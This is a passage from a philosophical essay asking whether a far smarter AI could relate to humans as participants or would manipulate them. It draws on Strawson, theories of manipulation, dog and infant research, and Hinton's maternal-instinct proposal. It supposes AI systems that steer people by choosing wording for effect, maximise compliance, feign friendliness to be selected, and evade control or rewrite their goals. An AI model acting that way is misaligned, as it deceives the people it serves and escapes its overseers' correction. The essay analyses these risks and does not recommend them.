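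A large gap might push the smarter agent towards the objective attitude in two ways. First, Strawson thinks we take this attitude towards people who seem incapable of ordinary relationships, for instance because they live in a fantasy or act on motives they are unaware of. A far smarter agent might find that this describes every human adult to some degree. It might see, for example, that a man is buying a sports car for a reason he doesn't recognise himself. Second, we can take the objective attitude towards normal people, to escape the strains of involvement, to help us set policy or out of curiosity. Strawson thinks humans can't keep this up for long, because our commitment to personal relationships runs too deep. But he says this about humans as they are, and an AI without that commitment might keep it up indefinitely.

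The main argument of his lecture, however, counts against this view. Strawson asks whether we would have to give up resentment and gratitude if determinism were true, or roughly, if prior causes fixed everything people do. He answers that believing causes fixed someone's behaviour is never our reason for taking the objective attitude to him. If determinism is true, it is true of everyone, including the people we thank and quarrel with. Similarly, being able to predict someone does not seem to make us take the objective attitude to him. A husband who forgets his anniversary may know exactly what his wife will say and still argue with her about it.

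So prediction alone gives the smarter agent no reason to stop treating people as participants. The comparison with determinism is imperfect, because determinism is a general theory, while the agent would have detailed knowledge of how a particular person works. Strawson himself says that when we take the objective attitude to a normal person for reasons of policy, we concentrate on understanding "how he works". Anyone with that understanding may be tempted to use it, but they can resist, and Strawson denies that detachment is simply the rational choice. He grants that beings might be more purely rational the more the objective attitude dominated their dealings, but adds that choosing to become like that would not necessarily be rational.

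Taking the objective attitude towards someone also need not involve manipulating them. A nurse may regard a delirious patient as someone to manage and still tell him nothing but the truth, and an owner who trains a dog with treats need not be deceiving it. An AI might lack resentment and gratitude altogether, but it would then lack them towards its equals too, and the gap in intelligence would not be the cause.

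### What philosophers mean by manipulation

The word "manipulation" covers a wide range of behaviour. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, starts by observing that manipulation and good arguments both get people to do things they were not initially inclined to do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Irving has failed to convince Tonya with reasons and considers other ways of getting what he wants. He could charm her, exaggerate, make her feel guilty, nag, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. Most people would call all of these manipulation, but philosophers have had trouble finding what they have in common.

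One idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken strictly, this covers very few cases. It would apply to subliminal advertising if that worked as well as people imagine, but Tonya keeps deliberating throughout everything Irving does to her, and the homeowner who hears about Friday deliberates too. A looser version, which Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend, treats manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This suits the manipulation claim better, because the homeowner doesn't know that the AI picked its sentence specifically for her, and the smarter the AI, the harder it would be for her to find out. But a teenager who nags for a new phone isn't hiding anything, and an AI could explain how it chooses what to say.

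Others treat manipulation as trickery. In a 1996 paper, Noggle argued that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards, and that a manipulator tries to make someone's mental states fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't fit the situation, and attention if it settles on something less relevant than it should. So a true statement can be a trick. If the deadline makes the homeowner think about Friday when she should be thinking about the fifteen years it will take to recover her money, the AI has manipulated her. The same sentence is a favour if she had already decided to buy and would have been annoyed to miss the subsidy. In both cases, how well the AI predicted her reaction doesn't affect whether it manipulated her.

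Whether an influence is manipulative can depend on whose standards decide what counts as a faulty state of mind. Noggle (1996) and Mills both use the manipulator's own standards, while Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard. An AI might sincerely believe that people would be better off without grief and talk a widower out of his. By its own standards it has corrected a faulty emotion, so on the first view it has not manipulated him. Werner (2024) objects that accounts centred on the influencer can't leave out whether the influencer's beliefs about the other person's ideal state are valid. The objective standard has a problem too, since a doctor who passes on an honest mistake would seem to be manipulating her patient. The disagreement may matter little between two people with much the same idea of a healthy mind, but an AI could have a very different one.

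A third family of accounts is about pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but takes it to stay on good terms. This kind of pressure falls between persuasion and coercion. It works because the patient needs the doctor, and it doesn't take much insight. An AI could put the same pressure on someone who depended on it for work or company, even if it understood her rather poorly.

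Noggle has since tried to explain trickery and pressure with a single account. He argues in a 2025 book that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake, a view he calls the Mistake Account. On this view, trickery induces a faulty state of mind, and pressure induces people to act against their own better judgement. The claim about pressure is open to doubt, because a father who buys his child a phone to end the nagging may have judged correctly that the peace is worth the money. But if the account is roughly right, an agent that induces no mistakes in people is not manipulating them, however much more intelligent it is.

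The manipulation claim is best supported by accounts that focus on how the influencer chooses a method. The philosopher Moti Gorin thinks manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, even when it works through a person's reasoning without subverting it. Michael Klenk thinks a manipulator disregards whether his method reveals any reason for the other person to do what he wants. The AI that sells heat pumps fits Klenk's description exactly. It said something true and perhaps useful, but it didn't consider usefulness when choosing what to say.

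### The teacher and the fraudster

A teacher wants her pupil to see that the first n odd numbers add up to n². She knows that he won't follow the algebra but that a drawing will convince him. The drawing starts with one dot and adds L-shaped borders of three, five and then seven dots, each of which makes a larger square. A fraudster knows his victim equally well. He knows she would laugh at a message about a lottery win but will send $2,000 if she reads that her grandson is in a foreign hospital. Suppose the teacher and the fraudster are both certain how the other person will respond, and both are right.

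On most of the accounts above, the teacher is not a manipulator even though her prediction is accurate, so accurate prediction is not enough for manipulation. Her drawing shows the pupil why the theorem is true, so it doesn't bypass his reason or leave him with a false belief, and she puts no pressure on him. The fraudster, by contrast, gives his victim a false belief and a fear that doesn't fit the facts.

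The two predictions also come true for different reasons. The teacher's prediction depends on the pupil being able to recognise a good proof. If she had wanted to convince him that the sum is n² + 1, she would have had no valid drawing to show him, and he might have found the error by adding 1 and 3. The fraudster's lie works equally well whether the grandson is ill or healthy. People can be predictable because they reason well, and we don't think an accountant has lost her independence because we can predict her answer to 7 × 8.

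A defender of the manipulation claim could ask about a less admirable teacher, who gets a bonus for every pupil who says he is convinced and would happily have used a fallacious proof if it had worked better. The valid drawing happens to work best, so her pupil understands exactly as much as the original teacher's pupil did. She has done nothing wrong to him on the trickery account, but on Klenk's account she has manipulated him, because she didn't care whether her method gave him a reason. This verdict seems harsh for one lesson but much less so for a whole career, because sooner or later a fallacy will work best. Likewise, a far smarter agent that maximised compliance over millions of conversations would be honest only when honesty happened to work best.

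The claim is still partly right, because the gap gives the smarter side a choice of methods and may hide that choice. Among equals, bad methods often fail. People see through flattery, compare notes and check the story about the rival buyer, so honest argument may be the best option even for someone who doesn't value honesty. A far smarter agent might be able to succeed with either honest argument or any of Irving's tactics, so its choice would depend on what it wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if manipulation is trickery, less intellectually sophisticated people are especially vulnerable to it.

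The homeowner would also have trouble telling which method the AI was using. An honest adviser who knew she wanted the subsidy would tell her that it ends on Friday, and so would the AI that only wants the sale. The two would have said different things if the pump had been a bad purchase, but she hears only one conversation and can't make that comparison.

Still, an agent with more methods won't necessarily use the worst ones. The Encyclopedia points out that manipulation also tempts the weak. Children may manipulate because they have no other way, or no equally effective one, to get what they want, and prisoners may do it to resist a system that has taken away their freedom. A far smarter agent would often have other options, such as paying for what it wants, doing the work itself, or proving its case. When it had a good case, manipulation would gain it little.

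### Whether a well-meaning agent could avoid steering people

Even an agent with no wish to manipulate anybody has to phrase things somehow, and it foresees what each phrasing will do. Human professionals face a mild form of this problem. A surgeon describing an operation has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, and some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose the operation if she tells them that 90% survive than if she tells them that 10% die.

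This example comes from the debate about nudges, which are subtle influences that officials or companies introduce to help people make better choices. Some defenders of nudges argue that because a surgeon has to frame the decision somehow, choosing the frame deliberately isn't manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Jones can't help bumping into people on a crowded subway car, and he uses this as cover to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes. He couldn't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't excuse bumping his rival off the train on purpose.

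The reply works well when applied to humans, because they mostly influence each other by accident. A perfect predictor would foresee every effect of its words. It would know, for example, that a particular patient would accept a treatment if it gave the survival figure first and refuse if it gave the mortality figure first. If foreseeing an effect were the same as steering someone towards it, the agent would be steering people whether it spoke or stayed silent.

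However, an agent can foresee how its words will affect a decision without using them to steer it. Suppose that 80% of patients accept the operation after hearing the survival figure and 60% after hearing the mortality figure. Then at least 20% would change their answer with the wording, and for them neither wording is neutral. The agent could give both figures and toss a coin for the order. The order would still sway some patients, but it wouldn't depend on the agent's own preference. The agent could also choose the explanation that best enables a patient to describe the operation and its risks in her own words. Or it could tell her that her answer seems to depend on the wording, which she might want to know about herself. All of these have foreseeable effects on her decision, but the agent doesn't choose any of them for those effects. In the earlier formula, it has replaced p(m) with a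 measure of how well she understands, which is something like what the teacher with the drawing was maximising.

A benevolent agent may find this too modest. If it is confident that the operation would save her life, it might prefer to maximise her welfare by choosing the wording that gets her to accept. The philosopher Massimo Renzo thinks that this would still be manipulation. In his view, the agent would be using her as a means, even though the goal is her own happiness, because she would no longer be free to choose whether and how to pursue that happiness.

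The usual case against paternalistic manipulation gets weaker as the gap in intelligence grows. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two objections to manipulation. The Kantian objection is that it insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. The welfarist objection is that it replaces the choices of people who probably know their own situation best with those of outsiders who probably lack critical information. A far smarter agent with access to a patient's records and everything she has written might lack little of that information. It would then have a better excuse for steering her than any human has had, which is a reason to expect some steering even from an agent that cares about people. But the Kantian objection doesn't depend on who knows more. The patient may also know things about what matters to her that nobody has written down, in which case the agent would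 have to ask her.

Asking for consent to influence seems like the natural solution, and it helps in some cases. People go to the theatre expecting the actors to play on their emotions, and chess players expect traps. Someone could ask an AI to nag her whenever she skips the gym. She knows what nagging is, can tell when it's happening, and can tell the AI to stop. On the hidden-influence account, her open consent might mean the AI isn't manipulating her at all, while on the pressure account it would still be manipulating her, but with her permission.

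Consent helps less when the influence is hard to understand. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulated consent is invalid, and the agent can predict how a person will respond to a request for consent, just as it can with any other message. If it can get almost anyone to buy a heat pump, it can presumably get almost anyone to consent. Part of this problem would go away if someone who gained nothing from a yes asked on the agent's behalf, or if the wording of the question were settled before the agent learned anything about the individual. But consent covers only what people have some grasp of, and a person who agrees to "influence me however you think best" has little idea what they are agreeing to.

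### Defining manipulation by AI systems

Definitions of manipulation written for human manipulators often require an intention, and it isn't obvious that software has any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imagined algorithm that tries different content, notifications and page designs and keeps whatever increases some target behaviour, such as buying a product or voting for a candidate. It could easily settle on tactics we would call manipulative if a person chose them. One could drop the requirement of intention, or keep it and deny that the algorithm manipulates anyone, but many people will find both options unappealing. Some philosophers say that such systems manipulate in a looser sense, or that their influence is "manipulation-like". Klenk's account applies to the algorithm directly, because it is designed without regard to whether its influence gives people reasons.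 One could also focus on the designers, who may have taken too little care to prevent manipulation even if they never intended it.

The puzzle is less severe for the agents in the argument from prediction. An agent that represents how a listener will respond, and chooses its words to get that response, meets most of the conditions for intending to influence the listener. It may not intend to lead the listener astray, but Marcia Baron argues that human manipulators don't need to intend this either. On her view, it is enough to aim to get someone to do what you want while being reckless about the means, even if you are unaware of this aim. Baron's test looks the most useful for AI, since developers can often say what a system optimises for and whether anything in its training penalises bad methods.

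Other recent work focuses more on incentives. *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) is about glasses that add computer-generated objects and characters to what the wearer sees. Rosenberg thinks they could be wonderful if they serve the wearer's interests and dangerous if they serve third parties, which could happen if the industry relies on advertising. In a short film he describes, a family wears them at a restaurant. The husband, wife and son each see a different waiter, adapted to that person, and the waiter reads their faces to sell them more. Rosenberg doesn't consider this kind of selling a threat to society, but he expects the same methods could spread propaganda.

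His remedies mostly target covertness. Virtual salespeople should look different from real ones, and they should disclose when they are promoting something and who is paying. This would help people who mistake an advertisement for a waiter. It would do less for the homeowner, who may already know that the AI works for a heat pump company, because knowing the sponsor wouldn't explain why the AI chose to mention Friday.

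Regulators can sometimes measure harm, which makes it an attractive criterion for manipulation. Anne Barnhill's definition includes something similar, that the manipulator's influence is typically against the target's self-interest. But few philosophers think manipulation is wrong only because it harms the target, and a harm test would miss an AI that steered a whole population towards choices that happened to suit the people in it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who proposed a legal right against manipulation in 2025 and applied it to AI among other things, thinks the law can manage with an approximate definition that covers the forms most in need of regulation.

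Shlomo Cohen (2025) abandons strict definitions and argues that an influence is more manipulative the more closely it resembles operating a machine. Relevant factors include whether the influencer works out how the other person thinks, exploits psychological weaknesses, conceals what he is doing and causes effects that the person doesn't want. An intelligence gap makes it easier to work out how people think and harder for them to notice what is being done, so on this view even an honest adviser who is far smarter might count as somewhat manipulative. This is probably the best philosophical support available for the manipulation claim. But Cohen also holds that everyone manipulates, that manipulation is not inherently bad, and that much of it makes social life easier, as when a host puts a nervous guest at ease. The concept is so broad that the claim could be true of a far smarter agent without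 distinguishing it from a good host.

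## The view that real relationships exist across the gap, as with pets and infants

People already live with creatures far less intelligent than themselves, so we can check both claims against ordinary life. The parity claim implies that nothing social happens between a woman and the dog she has kept for twelve years, and the manipulation claim implies that everything she does with the dog is manipulation. Most owners would deny both. Yet people who fear a far smarter agent sometimes say, usually as a warning, that it would keep us as pets.

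### What owners decide for their pets

A woman picks up the lead, and her dog runs to the door expecting a walk. She drives it to a clinic instead, where a vet castrates it. She may have good reasons, such as preventing unwanted puppies, but she can't explain them to the dog, and it never had a chance to object. Picking up the lead was also a trick, at least if she was counting on the dog to expect a walk.

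A dog's owner decides what it eats, when it goes out, which other dogs it meets and, quite often, when it dies. She trains it with biscuits, which works whether or not the dog understands what the rules are for. Before she bought it, breeders had partly decided what it would want by choosing its ancestors. Breeders have also produced pugs with faces so flat that many struggle to breathe, because buyers like the look. A far smarter agent with this much power over people could change what they are like as well as what they do.

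A defender of the manipulation claim can add that a pet's affection doesn't prove its relationship with its owner is fair. If people spent thousands of years keeping the friendly dogs and getting rid of the others, today's dogs would love their owners almost regardless of how they were treated. Likewise, humans might be happy under a far smarter agent because it had made them easy to please.

The point about affection seems correct, but much of the rest has little to do with manipulation, or even intelligence. A lead and a locked door work by force, which people also use against others as intelligent as themselves, and training a dog with biscuits doesn't have to involve deceit.

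The gap does limit a dog's power to refuse. A dog can refuse a bath because it knows what a bath is, but it can't refuse castration because it has no idea that anyone is considering it. A weaker party can object only to plans it can recognise, and people dealing with a far smarter agent could have the same problem.

### Whether dogs take part in the exchange

Within those limits, dogs might still be participants. In *Individual differences in cooperative communicative skills*, MacLean, Herrmann and colleagues (2017) studied how well dogs follow human communication. They gave 552 dogs 25 problem-solving tasks over four sessions of about an hour each. The dogs were pets, assistance dogs and explosive-detection dogs.

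In several tasks an experimenter hid a reward under one of two containers and then gave a hint. The dogs went first to the right container in 70% of trials when she pointed at it, 68% when she reached for it and 65% when she only turned her head towards it. With no hint they chose correctly in 45% of trials, so they weren't smelling the food. They did worse when the hint was physical. When the only clue was a bulge in a cloth or a rattle in a can, they chose correctly in 55% of trials, barely better than guessing.

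MacLean and his team then compared 430 of the dogs with 105 two-year-old children and 106 chimpanzees on eight tasks that all three species had done in similar form, to see whether individuals that do well at one kind of social task also do well at others. They resampled the data 10,000 times and had a program sort the tasks into two groups each time. Following a point, a gaze and a reach fell into the same group at least 90% of the time in dogs and children, but only 48% of the time on average in chimpanzees. So dogs and toddlers seem to have a cluster of communicative skills that varies separately from their skill with physical problems, and chimpanzees don't seem to.

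MacLean and colleagues cite earlier work in which dogs did better than apes at using human signals. Yet chimpanzees are much better than dogs at physical problems, and most people would place them closer to humans in general intelligence. This is a problem for the parity claim, because if social dealings required rough equality, chimpanzees should be the easier partners. A narrow ability to read people may therefore matter more for getting along with them than the overall gap in intelligence.

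Some researchers dispute the comparison between dogs and apes. Hopkins, Russell and colleagues (2013), in *Are Chimpanzees Really So Poor at Understanding Imperative Pointing?*, tested chimpanzees on a request made by pointing and found that they performed about as well as pet dogs had in other studies, though individuals varied a lot. They suspect that small differences in method have large effects. *Testing dogs in ape-like conditions* (2019) addresses the related criticism that researchers have tested dogs and apes under systematically different conditions, and examines the effect of placing a barrier between the dog and the task. These objections weaken the claim that dogs are special, but not the claim that they follow human signals. If chimpanzees can follow those signals too, then people can communicate with one more species despite the gap in intelligence.

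Dogs also communicate with people. In *Showing—intentional communication—in dogs (Canis familiaris)*, Heberlein, Oberliessen and colleagues (2025) let 21 dogs watch someone hide a piece of sausage in one of three boxes that hung out of their reach. Sometimes the owner watched too, and sometimes she waited outside. She then sat in the room for a minute without speaking. The dogs looked back and forth between her and the right box, or walked between them, more often when she had not seen the hiding. Excitement at her return probably doesn't explain this alone, because the dogs looked at the three boxes about equally often overall in both conditions. They may have been responding to her absence rather than understanding that she lacked knowledge, but either way they showed her the right box more often when she needed the information.

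### Attachment

A relationship usually involves a particular partner, so it matters whether dogs are attached to their own owners or treat them as interchangeable sources of food. The psychologist Mary Ainsworth developed the standard test of attachment, the Strange Situation, for infants. A parent and infant enter an unfamiliar room, a stranger joins them, and the parent leaves and comes back. In 1998 József Topál and colleagues adapted the test for 51 dogs and their owners, and concluded that adult dogs show patterns of attachment to their owners much like those of infants to their mothers.

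Later researchers have mostly agreed that dogs form attachment bonds with their caregivers. *Secure base effect in former shelter dogs and other family dogs* (2021) lists four signs of such a bond, and dogs seem to show all of them. They stay close to their caregiver in new situations, show distress at separation, go to the caregiver when something frightens them, and explore more when the caregiver is there. In *Attachment security in companion dogs*, Solomon, Beetz and colleagues (2018) adapted Ainsworth's classification of infant attachment to 59 dogs and classed 61% as secure and 39% as insecure. The share of secure infants in ordinary samples is similar.

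The test has problems. Rehn, McGowan and Keeling (2013), in *Evaluating the Strange Situation Procedure (SSP)*, put 12 beagles through it twice, once with a familiar person and a stranger and once with two strangers. The beagles explored more with the familiar person than with the stranger, as attachment would predict. But when both people were strangers, the dogs also explored more with the one who took the familiar person's place in the sequence. Some of what looks like a secure base may therefore reflect the order of events. The test may also be too mild for modern pets. *Hierarchy-Dependent Behaviour of Dogs in the Strange Situation Test* (2025) describes how researchers now play dogs an eight-second growl beforehand because the average pet no longer gets nervous enough.

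The exploration results are therefore weaker than they look. But dogs also get distressed at separation and seek out their owners when frightened, and those findings don't depend on the exploration results, so dogs probably do form bonds with particular people. However, the test measures a dependent's bond with a protector, not the friendship between near-equals that Aristotle had in mind. This bond also gives the owner more power, since an animal that hates being alone is easier to control.

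### Gaze and oxytocin

The best-known evidence that the bond is mutual concerns oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding between mothers and infants. In 2015 Miho Nagasawa and colleagues measured it in the urine of dogs and their owners before and after they spent thirty minutes together. It rose in dogs that gazed at their owners for a long time and in those owners, but not in hand-reared wolves or their owners. In a second experiment, giving dogs oxytocin through the nose increased their gazing, and their owners' oxytocin then rose too. Nagasawa's team proposed that dogs and humans had evolved a loop in which gaze raises oxytocin, which leads to affection and more gaze.

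The comparison with wolves does not hold up well. Kekecs, Szollosi and colleagues (2016), in *Oxytocin-gaze positive loop and the coevolution of human–dog bonds*, reanalysed the data from the first experiment and found that the owner's sex mattered more than the animal's species. Oxytocin rose in women with dogs and in women with wolves, and stayed flat or fell slightly in men. Women made up 82% of the dog owners but only 55% of the wolf owners. With only 11 wolves in the sample, the experiment would have missed the correlation 71% of the time even if gaze had affected wolf owners as much as dog owners.

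Other researchers have had trouble finding the basic effect. In *The Role of Oxytocin in the Dog–Owner Relationship*, Marshall-Pescini, Schaebs and colleagues (2019) tested 20 women and their dogs. Each woman cuddled her own dog for fifteen minutes. On other days she cuddled someone else's dog, stroked a toy dog, or stroked her own dog with an artificial hand while wearing dark glasses and looking away. The dogs also cuddled with someone they knew only slightly. Overall, oxytocin did not rise in the dogs or the women, whoever they were with, though individual responses varied a lot.

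Wirobski, Range and colleagues (2021), in *Life experience rather than domestication accounts for dogs' increased oxytocin release*, compared 10 wolves and 11 dogs that were hand-raised in the same way and then kept in packs. Both groups preferred the person who had raised them to someone merely familiar. Physical contact was not associated with higher oxytocin in either group, but in a separate group of 10 pet dogs, contact with their owners was. The samples are small, but the results suggest that living in someone's home matters more for this response than thousands of years of domestication.

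Even a dog's gaze may not mean what its owner thinks. *Dogs showed lower parasympathetic activity during mutual gazing while owners did not* (2023) reports that when dogs looked at their owners, activity fell in the part of the nervous system that calms the body. The dogs may have been uneasy and wanting something. The researchers detected no change in the owners. The hormone evidence therefore adds little to the case for a mutual bond. The better evidence of people's attachment to their dogs is how much they spend on them, and how they rearrange holidays around them and grieve for them.

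### Pets that steer people

If dogs and cats can also get people to do things, influence across the gap runs both ways. In *Deceptive-like behaviour in dogs (Canis familiaris)* (2017), Marianne Heberlein and colleagues tested whether dogs would mislead a person. The 27 dogs (the number comes from Smithsonian magazine's *Dogs Use Deception to Get Treats, Study Shows*) first got to know two women, one who gave them food and one who kept it for herself. Each dog could then lead one of the women to one of three boxes, which held a sausage, a dry biscuit or nothing. Afterwards the dog could lead its owner to a box, and the owner always handed over whatever was inside. A dog that took the selfish woman to the empty box could therefore still get the sausage from its owner.

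On the first day, the dogs led the generous woman to the sausage more often than chance. By the second day, they were also leading the selfish woman to the sausage less often than chance, and to the empty box more often than they led the generous one. This change suggests that the dogs learned partly from what happened to the sausage, so they need not have worked out what the selfish woman believed.

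The 2025 study made this kind of learning harder. The 23 dogs in its second experiment were tested in a different setting from the one where they had learned which woman was generous, and they had no later turn with their owner. Heberlein and colleagues found that the dogs still showed the selfish woman an empty hiding place. Reward alone is therefore a less likely explanation, but the behaviour is also harder to explain as a plan to get the sausage.

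Cats use a less elaborate method. In *The cry embedded within the purr* (2009), McComb, Taylor and colleagues played people recordings, at the same volume, of cats purring when they wanted food and when they didn't. Listeners, even those who had never owned a cat, judged the hungry purrs more urgent and less pleasant. National Geographic's *Cats manipulate their owners with a cry embedded in a purr* reports that the study used 10 cats and 50 listeners, and that the hungry purrs had an extra peak at around 380 hertz, close to the pitch of a crying baby. When McComb's team removed only this peak, the purrs seemed much less urgent.

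Here the less intelligent animal exploits a weakness in the more intelligent one. The purr makes people feel the urgency they would feel for a distressed infant, so they feed the cat. The cat doesn't need to predict anything or understand why the sound works, because it can learn by trial and error which purr gets someone out of bed. The argument for the manipulation claim is that greater intelligence allows better prediction, which in turn allows manipulation, but an animal that happens to make the right noise needs neither. Understanding the trick, even from reading McComb's paper, gives the owner little protection.

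The economist Tyler Cowen applies examples like these to AI in *The canine model of AGI* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He asks who has a superintelligent ability to manipulate humans right now, and answers that babies and dogs do. People buy dogs toys, clothes and advanced surgery. Humans fed the friendly dogs and helped them breed, so dogs got all this by being friendly rather than by fighting us. Cowen expects chatbots to develop in the same way. People will keep and recommend the bots that please them, so those bots will spread, and both sides may gain.

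Cowen is right that the less intelligent side can have a lot of influence. But he explains dogs' influence by co-evolution and selection for friendliness, and he mentions that we spay many of them. That history has benefited dogs as a lineage, but a spayed dog gains nothing from there being many other dogs. An individual dog mostly influences things its owner doesn't mind giving, such as snacks and a place on the sofa, and has no say in whether it is spayed.

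Dogs also seem to benefit from the strong response humans already had to helpless infants. *Pet Face*, a review of research on pets and people, describes a brain-imaging study in which women looked at pictures of their own child and their own dog. Both activated regions involved in emotion, reward and affiliation, though only the child activated some further reward regions that matter for bonds between humans. An AI has no evolved response to infant features such as large eyes. If humans are to influence a far smarter agent the way dogs influence us, someone will have to build a comparable response into it.

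In Cowen's version of the analogy, the AI is the dog, and humans choose which bots survive. This gives humans an advantage that dogs never had, because dogs didn't breed their owners. But selecting for friendly behaviour works best on an animal that can't keep up an act. A dog may briefly mislead someone about food, but it can't behave well for years while waiting for a chance to behave badly. A far smarter agent might be able to, so choosing the bots that please us could select for skill at pleasing us rather than for real friendliness.

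The wolves that Wirobski's team studied are slightly more encouraging, because they preferred the people who had raised them even though nobody had bred them for friendliness. So some bonds across a gap come from upbringing and don't require thousands of years of selection. But wolves, like humans, are social mammals that raise their young in families, which probably made the bonds possible.

### Infants and dependent adults

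A three-month-old baby can't follow a pointing finger or understand an argument, and it depends on other people for everything. Its parents make nearly all the decisions for it that owners make for dogs. Yet few people conclude that the parents have no relationship with their baby or that they are manipulating it. A father may later deceive the child in a small way, such as by hiding spinach in the pasta sauce, but most of their relationship doesn't involve deception.

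But babies usually grow up, and this affects how parents treat them from the start. Strawson observed that parents deal with creatures who are potentially, and increasingly, capable of the full range of human attitudes, so their treatment of a child moves from managing it towards reasoning with it. A mother who explains to her baby why it needs an injection knows that it can't follow her. She is partly talking to the person it will become, who may ask her in thirty years to account for what she did. Humans would not normally catch up with a far more intelligent agent, and the gap might widen.

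Adults with severe cognitive disabilities are a better test, because the gap between them and their carers may never close. The American philosopher Eva Feder Kittay has written about this partly from her experience with her daughter Sesha, who has such disabilities. Sesha does not speak, but she loves music and gives and receives affection. In *Love's Labor* (1999), Kittay argues that theories of justice go wrong when they start with independent equals who bargain. Everyone begins life dependent on someone, most people become dependent again, and society could not continue if nobody looked after them.

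Kittay also distinguishes unequal power from domination. A carer has far more power than the person in her charge, but she dominates that person only if she uses that power against the person's interests and for morally illegitimate purposes. The distinction also helps with the pet analogy. Treating a dog's infected tooth against its will is an exercise of power. Breeding a pug that can hardly breathe, because buyers like its flat face, looks more like domination, though the animal understands equally little in both cases.

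Care of this kind still needs a response from the weaker side. Nel Noddings, another philosopher in the ethics of care, holds that a caring relationship is complete only when the person cared for responds in some way, as when a baby smiles or relaxes. A man who can't speak can turn his head away from the spoon, and a good carer will stop and try to find out whether he is full or dislikes the food. His refusal affects what she does, though he could not make her respect it. So ethicists of care have an alternative to the parity claim, which is that a relationship requires each side to be able to respond to the other. This takes much less intelligence than following the other's reasoning.

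One objection is that these carers are human. They were once infants, they may one day need the same care, and relatives, neighbours and courts can step in if they behave badly. Kittay thinks that being a human child of human parents matters morally, and she has objected strongly to philosophers who compare people like her daughter with animals of similar measured ability. If she is right, her account of care may not extend to an AI, which would not be human and would never have been a child.

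Belonging to the same species doesn't guarantee good treatment. In 1972 television reporters filmed residents of Willowbrook, a New York state institution for people with intellectual disabilities, naked and filthy in crowded wards. The gap between the residents and the staff was no wider than the one between Sesha and her mother. Some of the difference in treatment came from money and staffing, since even a kind attendant can't feed dozens of people well. But the state could have paid for more attendants, and for years it chose not to. The weaker side can do little to decide whether a relationship across such a gap is good or terrible.

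### Hinton's proposal

Because so much depends on what the stronger side wants, one response is to make AI care about people. Geoffrey Hinton proposed this at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, when he suggested building something like maternal instincts into AI. He thinks people will not be able to keep far smarter systems submissive, because such systems will find ways around any control. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother. The baby has this control because mothers evolved to care about their babies and to find their crying hard to bear. Hinton admitted that he didn't know how to do the same for an AI, and urged researchers to work on it.

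The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, speaking at the same conference, thought this was the wrong way to frame the problem. She wants AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, was more sympathetic. He said he had long favoured building fixed objectives into AI systems, including empathy and submission to humans, which he compared to animals' evolved drives. He also pointed out that the parenting drive leads humans and many other species to look after helpless young of other kinds. Dogs and cats presumably benefit from this.

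"Control" seems too strong a word for what babies do. A baby can get its mother out of bed, but it has no influence over where the family lives, and she will overrule it whenever she thinks its safety is at risk. People under a motherly AI might likewise be safe and well fed but have very little say, like the dog that gets expensive surgery without knowing why it is at the clinic. This is essentially Li's objection. A defender of Hinton could answer that good mothers want their children to become independent, so an AI modelled on them would let people make decisions where it could. But a mother can do this because her child is catching up with her, and people might not catch up with a far more intelligent AI.

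The biology may not apply to AI either. Evolution favoured maternal care because mothers share genes with their children, yet some mothers still neglect or harm their babies. Developers would have to train an AI to have the same concern, and then work out whether it had that concern or only imitated it convincingly.

Hinton's proposal exposes a weakness in the parity argument's assumption that the stronger side can withdraw its kindness at any time. A mother can't simply decide to stop caring whether her baby lives. The baby's cry constrains her at least as much as a threat would, though the baby has nothing to trade or threaten her with. In the bargaining model, too, enough care can replace exchange.

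An AI's care might be easier to remove, because the AI could perhaps alter its own goals. Hinton answers that most mothers would refuse to switch off their maternal instinct, because they don't want their babies to die, and that a caring AI would refuse for the same reason. This argument holds only if the AI's care is real. Developers could also retrain the AI to be less devoted if they thought that might be more profitable.

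## The view that language keeps humans within reach of a smarter agent

Some people think that pets and infants are poor models for humans living with a far smarter agent, because humans have language, can reason about almost any subject and can draw on what earlier generations learned. An owner who has her dog castrated can't explain to it why. But a doctor who proposes an operation to a woman can tell her what he would cut, what might go wrong and what will probably happen if she does nothing, and she can ask him to wait until after her daughter's wedding.

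Dogs follow a pointing finger, but pointing works best for things that are present. Reasons, promises and offers are often about things that are absent, haven't happened yet or may never happen. A landlord's offer, "If you move out by June, I'll pay you $10,000," makes one future event depend on another. The tenant can accept, refuse, ask for $12,000, or complain in July that the money hasn't arrived. According to the parity claim, a large gap in intelligence destroys this give and take, but the tenant can take part without being as clever as the landlord.

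Language also exposes people to forms of manipulation that don't work on animals. For example, a scammer can trick a person with a false story about a grandson in a foreign hospital, but can't trick a dog that way. So humans' ability to talk with a far smarter agent doesn't refute the manipulation claim, because language makes honest dealings possible but also allows many more kinds of dishonest ones.

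### Whether humans crossed a threshold

People who worry about superintelligent AI often compare its future relationship with humans to that between humans and chimpanzees. Humans are smarter and largely decide what happens to chimpanzees. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a LessWrong essay whose writer labels it "underinformed musings", points out that this is only one case. Chimpanzees don't dominate the lions and leopards they live alongside, which quite often kill them. The writer knows of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls it or is safe from the others. Humans therefore probably dominate chimpanzees because they have crossed some threshold that no other animal has, not just because they are further along the same scale of intelligence.

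Several commenters thought the threshold was the ability to accumulate knowledge over generations. One of them summarised Joseph Henrich's argument in *The Secret of Our Success* that chimpanzees beat humans on some tests of working memory and reaction speed, but humans are much better at learning from demonstration, so their techniques can improve over many lifetimes. Most people can learn arithmetic, though few could have invented the numerals. Some small, isolated societies have lost the ability to make complex things such as boats.

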